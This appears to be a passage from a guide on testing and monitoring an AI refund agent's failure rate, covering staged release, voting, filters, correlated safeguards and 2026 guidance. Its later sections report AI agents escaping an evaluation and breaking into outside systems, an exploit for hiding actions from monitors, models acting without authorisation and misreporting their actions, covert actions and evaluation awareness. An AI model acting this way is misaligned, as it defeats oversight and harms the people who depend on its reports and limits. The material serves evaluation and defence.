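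A $20 limit on refunds without approval reduces the loss from each failure but not the number of failures. A hundred unauthorised refunds a month would cost at most $2,000. If the owner's concern is money, that may be good enough, but the claim should state a dollar amount instead of a number of refunds. The shop also needs a limit per order, or a customer could collect $20 several times on the same order.

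In a staged release, the agent starts with a small share of real customers. At 5% of traffic, the current bound allows up to 5 unauthorised refunds a month, but collecting 30,000 conversations would take six months. The shop can collect them in one month if the agent handles 30% of conversations and staff approve every refund before the shop pays it, which would take staff about 120 hours. The shop counts every wrong refund the agent proposes as a failure, even if staff stop it. If there are no failures in 30,000 conversations, the shop can stop checking every refund.

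| Option | Bound on unauthorised refunds a month | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 3,000 clean tests | 100 | No further work |
| 3,000 clean tests, all on refund requests | 20 | Code must block refunds that nobody requested |
| 30,000 clean tests | 10 | Ten times as much testing |
| Staff approve every refund | 10 | 400 hours a month, and staff must catch 90% |
| $20 limit on each refund | 100, worth up to $2,000 | Staff handle larger refunds |
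| A month at 30% of traffic with approval, then full release | 10 | About 120 hours, once |

The last option looks best for this shop because the evidence comes from real customers and staff stop most of the wrong refunds in the meantime. But if staff notice only 90% of wrong proposals, the bound rises from 10 a month to about 11. The option also provides little evidence about fraudsters, who may arrive only after they hear that the agent is easy to fool, so the shop should probably keep the $20 limit as well.

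### Making the agent more consistent

The shop may also be able to lower the failure rate. The easiest change is to set the temperature to zero, which roughly halved the share of prompts whose labels changed in Larsen's study of refusals. Batch-independent computation removes most of the remaining variation. But temperature zero can make a conversation that usually ends in a wrong refund end that way every time. The average failure rate may therefore rise or fall, so the shop has to repeat the whole test.

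A second method is to run the decision several times and take a vote. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google did this with mathematics problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised accuracy on a set of school-level problems by 17.9 percentage points. If a conversation leads to a wrong refund with probability p, the majority of three independent runs is wrong with probability

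3p² − 2p³

If a single run wrongly grants a refund with probability p, a majority vote of three runs does so 0.03% of the time at p = 1% but 65% of the time at p = 60%, so voting makes the worst conversations slightly worse. Requiring all three runs to agree before paying suits refunds better, because it lowers the probability of a wrong refund to p³, or 22% at p = 60%. However, if the agent correctly grants a valid refund in 95% of runs, all three agree only 86% of the time, and staff have to handle the rest. Voting doesn't help with conversations that fail every time. The shop therefore needs to test the voting system on whole conversations, and can't calculate its failure rate from the average for single runs.

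Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filtering the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing by about 24%. A refund is easier to check than a piece of text, because a program can compare it with the order and return the same result every time. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every action through a check that the agent can neither disable nor alter. After adding or changing a filter, the shop should retest it with refunds known to be wrong, and with valid ones to see how many it blocks.

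Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They trained a model to give the same answer it had given to a plain prompt when the prompt also contained something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak (text meant to get round refusals). A second version trained the model's internal activity to match instead of its words. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%.

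That is a large improvement in robustness, but the method doesn't directly target variation between identical runs. It also depends on the plain answer being right. If the agent wrongly grants a refund when a customer asks politely, this training would teach it to grant the refund however the customer asks.

Even effective training can leave too many failures. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, training o3 to reason about a rule against deception before acting reduced its covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of tests. OpenAI says that rare but serious failures remained, and that part of the improvement may come from evaluation awareness. If the shop's agent failed in 0.4% of conversations, it would issue 400 unauthorised refunds a month. Training can change any of a model's behaviours, so the shop would have to repeat every test after training the agent.

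### Why layers protect less than their multiplied rates suggest

Suppose the shop has a second model review each refund. The agent proposes a wrong refund in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the reviewer misses 1 in 100 of the wrong refunds that the shop's testers wrote. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, or one unauthorised refund a month, but only if the two models fail independently. The general rule is

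P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the agent has failed)

Suppose a tenth of the agent's failures come from forged delivery emails that also fool the reviewer every time, and the reviewer misses 1% of the other failures. It then misses 10.9% of the agent's failures overall, so the shop pays about 11 unauthorised refunds a month, which is over its limit. The correlation between the two models' failures in this example is only about 0.03, so the shop could easily overlook it.

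Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. The shop could get that evidence by running the reviewer on refunds the agent got wrong. If it has only three such refunds and the reviewer catches all three, the reviewer's true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. A program that reads the order database, or a person who phones the courier, is less likely than a second language model to share the agent's mistakes.

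Large developers also rely on layers of protection. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone, and describes several layers so that if one fails, others can limit the harm.

One weakness can defeat more than one layer, though. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An agent that escapes its isolated environment could also use such an exploit to avoid detection. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators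 have not verified this.

### Rules and guidance in late 2026

No official document sets a failure rate the shop must meet or a number of tests it must run. In the United States, the closest guidance is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have replaced it, and compliance is voluntary.

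The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 presents the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues draw on their study of agents to ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn readers that a single run does not establish a reliable capability. They also ask that reports state whether the system will assist a person or act alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an unsupervised agent.

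NIST's approach seems right for average rates, but the Princeton group's argument is stronger when the claim is about how an agent behaves on a particular task.

Published guidance also tends to leave gaps on agents' reliability. The International Network's July guidance leaves the subject to other publications, including the NIST draft that the Princeton group considers too limited. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a second draft whose comment period ended on 6 October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The shop could use it to help plan its tests.

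Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, will require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It sets no numerical threshold. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

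Developers have started to write safety cases for training as well as release. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under them, a company would write a safety case before each major training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. These measures are sensible because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead.

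The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover neither internal use nor public release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. By 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, alongside a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

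InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal report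 that the model would proceed without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Persistence may explain both the improvement and the problem, since an agent that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through ones its user wanted to keep. A developer who assumed that GPT-6 Astra's safety results still applied to GPT-6.1 Astra would have missed the problem.

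GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also exceeded its scope in tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra could tamper with software that its targets relied on. It completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra may have detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI may have been consistent in releasing GPT-6 and holding back GPT-6.1 if its safeguards were enough for GPT-6 but not for GPT-6.1. Outsiders can't check this from the press reports, which give neither GPT-6.1's failure rates nor the threshold it missed.

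OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, a reader would need the rates of unauthorised and undisclosed actions for all three versions on the same tests.

### When to test again

The shop doesn't have to repeat every test after every change, but it should decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

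| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, further training or compression | Everything, with staff approving refunds again |
| Temperature or voting rule | The full set of test conversations |
| Agent's instructions or the refund policy | Refund requests, including all that failed before |
| Tools, database or serving software | Whole tasks that use them, including cases where a tool returns an error |
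| Filter or approval rule | Known wrong refunds and a sample of valid ones |
| New language, product range or group of customers | A new sample of conversations from that group |
| An unauthorised refund in real use | Many variants of that request, repeated |
| Unexplained change in the daily test prompts | The saved earlier configuration, to find the cause |

After a change of model, the shop could go back to approving every refund itself until it has another 30,000 clean conversations, which takes nine days at full traffic. A shop that edits the agent's instructions every week would never collect that many on one version. It would do better to save up small edits and make them once a month.

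Systems that learn from experience make this harder, because they change without anybody releasing a new version. Pan and colleagues would treat each change the system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and tests, and would have a person confirm the important changes.

### Monitoring after release

Tests can miss kinds of failure that appear only in use, as OpenAI found with its internal model for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model and added a monitor before restoring access. The monitor follows the whole course of a task instead of judging each action alone. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

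The shop can start by counting unauthorised refunds each month. Before release, it should choose the number that will trigger an alarm. If it chooses 16, an agent running exactly at the limit of 10 a month would set off the alarm about once in 20 months. An agent whose rate had doubled to 20 would set it off in 84% of months. These figures assume the shop finds every unauthorised refund. If it checks only a random tenth of refunds, it would find no unauthorised ones in 37% of months with an agent at the limit.

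A count of failures should also be read against how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analyse Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 events but a rate of 0.593 per 1,000 miles. For the shop, 12 unauthorised refunds in December could be an improvement on 8 in November if the number of conversations doubled.

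Clustered failures can make an apparent trend unreliable. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than independent events would. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero, and they recommended more monitoring instead of a report of progress. The shop's failures may also cluster if one customer posts a trick that works and fifty others copy it. The shop should then block refunds of that type at once, without waiting for the monthly count to reach 16.

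### Questions for a reader of someone else's safety claim

A buyer, a regulator or a journalist usually sees only the finished claim. These questions help to find out how much supports it:

1. Which version, settings and safeguards did the company test, and are they the ones in use now?
2. What exactly counts as a failure, and who decides the borderline cases?
3. Does the rate refer to responses, conversations or tasks, and how many failures a month would it allow at the expected level of use?
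4. How many different prompts were there, and how many runs of each? "3,000 tests" may mean 100 prompts.
5. Where did the prompts come from, and do they include people who are trying to make the system fail?
6. Did the company fix the number of tests in advance, or did it rerun failures and add tests after seeing the results?
7. How often does the grader miss a real failure, and on whose outputs did anyone measure that?
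8. If there were no failures, what is the upper bound, and does it apply to new prompts or only to the ones tested?
9. If the claim relies on several safeguards, did anyone test them together, on failures that the model really produced?
10. Could the model tell that it was in a test, and what did the company do to find out?
11. What would make the company withdraw the system, and who has the authority to do it?
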